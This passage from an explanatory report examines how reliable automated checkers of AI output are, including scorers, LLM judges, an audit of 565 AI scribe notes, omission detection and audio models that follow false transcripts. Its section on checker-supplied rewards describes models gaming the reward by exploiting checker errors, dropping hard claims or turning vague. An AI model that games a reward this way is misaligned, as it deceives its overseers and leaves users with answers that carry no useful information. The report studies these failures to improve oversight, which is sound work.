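| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but nearly useless on LFQA. Longer evidence may be part of the reason. Answer length can't fully explain the difference, because the same model did best on HAGRID, which also has long answers.

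Past performance was a poor guide to choosing a scorer. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three of the first four datasets and used it on the remaining one. On average, the chosen scorer was 0.17 below the best one for that dataset, while MiniCheck was only 0.04 below when used for every dataset. A company that wants to know whether a checker works on its own documents therefore needs people to label a sample of them.

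Asking a large language model to judge whether a source supports a statement was more dependable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about a hundred times as much as the cheaper scorers and returned no usable score for 15% of the statements.

Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 independently label 160 statements. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but two models from different companies can evidently make the same judgement for reasons that people don't share. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's.

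### When a checker supplies the reward

Ding and colleagues note that researchers have moved from using human ratings of quotations to directly rewarding models for citations and for declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. For such training, an automated checker can score millions of answers with little human effort. The model then learns to produce answers that score well, including ones that exploit the checker's mistakes.

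A model could also earn this reward by copying source text and leaving out hard-to-support statements, which raise scores on Gao and colleagues' benchmark, or by being vague. "The driver talked about the van" is fully supported whether or not the driver saw it, so a model that wrote every summary this way would earn a high reward while giving the claims department no useful information.

Developers can make this harder by also rewarding complete and correct answers, but they then need a reliable way to measure completeness. WebGPT's training included another safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Even so, training could easily over-optimize the reward model, so that its scores kept rising after people had stopped preferring the answers. Developers can detect this only by continuing to ask people which answers they prefer.

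### The audit of 565 clinical notes

A checker's verdicts also depend on what its operator tells it to count as an error. *One note in three*, the August 2026 audit of three commercial AI scribes, provides the clearest measurement of this. Its researchers work at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in convincing buyers that evaluation is difficult. But they used none of their products in the audit, and they released their prompts and findings.

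The three scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two scribes heard audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote two versions of each note. None had access to a patient record.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these with the full transcript and note. Both had instructions to reject an alleged error if they could reasonably defend the note. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

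The panel upheld 618 findings, about 10% of those it reviewed. Several searches could report the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The panel upheld at least one finding in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes.

The largest group, with 111 findings, involved allergies and medication. One note listed paracetamol at half the prescribed dose. The second largest, with 93, involved invented identities. For example, a scribe called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two scribes also recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Access to patient records might have prevented some of these errors. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

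The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the alleged errors, drawn from 115 notes, again with a more lenient instruction. It now had to uphold a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before signing it, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The model, the transcripts and the notes stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld |
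|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Changing the model under the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error, while adding the rest of the panel to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference. A vendor could honestly report that either 28% or 97% of the same notes contain an error. The error rate e in the formula for the remaining error rate is meaningless without a definition of what counts as an error. A clinic can compare two scribes only if the same reviewer judges both under the same instruction.

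Human reviewers didn't settle which standard was right. In blind tests, a physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 findings in their samples that the panel had rejected to be genuine errors. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept any error pointed out to them, much as readers are influenced by a draft.

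### Models that miss what isn't there

The panel upheld 32% of alleged errors in doses and other measured values and 25% of alleged fabrications, but only 6% of alleged omissions. A reviewer can look up a dose in the transcript but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a separate test of 40 of the rejected omissions, ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

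The same team tested automated checking for omissions more directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took accurate notes, either removed a known fact or added or altered one, and measured how often an AI judge scored the faulty note below the accurate one, where 50% is chance. Eight versions of the judge scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

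Telling the judges to look for omissions mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not the notes were accurate. Two of the versions with this instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the accurate ones. Rewording the instruction, asking eight times and letting a program optimize the prompt didn't produce a usable detector either.

The model was better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A question like "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" gives the model a specific fact to check, unlike "is anything missing?" The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones.

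Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an important omission, which is about the 15% the audit found. At those rates, the model flags 55 of the 150 and 53 of the other 850. A doctor who reviews only the flagged notes reads 108 instead of 1,000, and about half of them have an important omission, but the doctor misses the other 95 faulty notes. The clinic would also have to set its own threshold, because the experiment's thresholds didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The method also fails when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note.

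People don't seem to have this weakness. In Biro's experiment with drafted replies to patients, doctors caught about as many omissions as other errors, though they missed most of both.

### Audio models that follow the transcript

All of these checkers compared one text with another, so none could have found the "n't" missing from the transcript of the adjuster's call. A model that can process sound could check the recording, but it may rely on the transcript if it has both.

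Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, used 57,602 tests in eight languages to measure whether models follow a recording or a transcript that contradicts it. Each test paired a recording of a short sentence with a transcript that had one detail changed, such as a number or a "not". The model had to choose between two answers, one matching the recording and one matching the transcript. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard.

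Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When Billa replaced the audio with an accurate automatic transcript, so that both sources were text, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, so errors in processing the audio don't explain the difference. Both models followed false transcripts about four times as often in Chinese as in English. Newer models have replaced them and may do better, but a company would need to test them to know.

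In tests in English and Japanese, telling Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the share of answers that followed the false transcript from 19% to 33%. Telling it that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript reduced the share to 3.8%, but a routine check can't honestly include that warning for every call.

This result isn't evidence against a blind second transcription, because Gemini had the false transcript in its prompt while transcribing. A safer design would give the model only the recording and a neutral question, such as whether the driver saw the van, which is the same precaution that protects human listeners from priming. Separate software could then compare the model's answer with the summary.

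### Dividing the work

A model checker's great advantage is that it can check every output, including those a human reviewer might skip at the end of the day. The audit of the 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees, or 94 cents per note. Models are best at comparing specific statements with a text. *One note in three* cites a study in which the best AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. A company could reasonably use software to confirm that quotations are exact, and a tested model to look for wrong doses, dates and names.

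How much a person adds to a model's check depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose a model and an adjuster each find 60% of the errors in a set of summaries. Together they overlook 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are unrelated, but 40% if their misses are identical, in which case the second check adds nothing. If both read only the transcript, both miss every error made in transcription, so having the adjuster repeat the model's comparison is a poor use of time.

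People are more useful for work that the model can't do or that nobody should trust it to do alone. They have to decide what a summary must include and how serious a discrepancy must be to count as an error. They also have to label a sample of real outputs so that the company knows how many errors its checker misses. On individual claims, the adjuster could listen to the few seconds about the van before seeing the summary or the model's verdict, since hearing that the summary had passed an automated check would give the adjuster one more reason not to listen.
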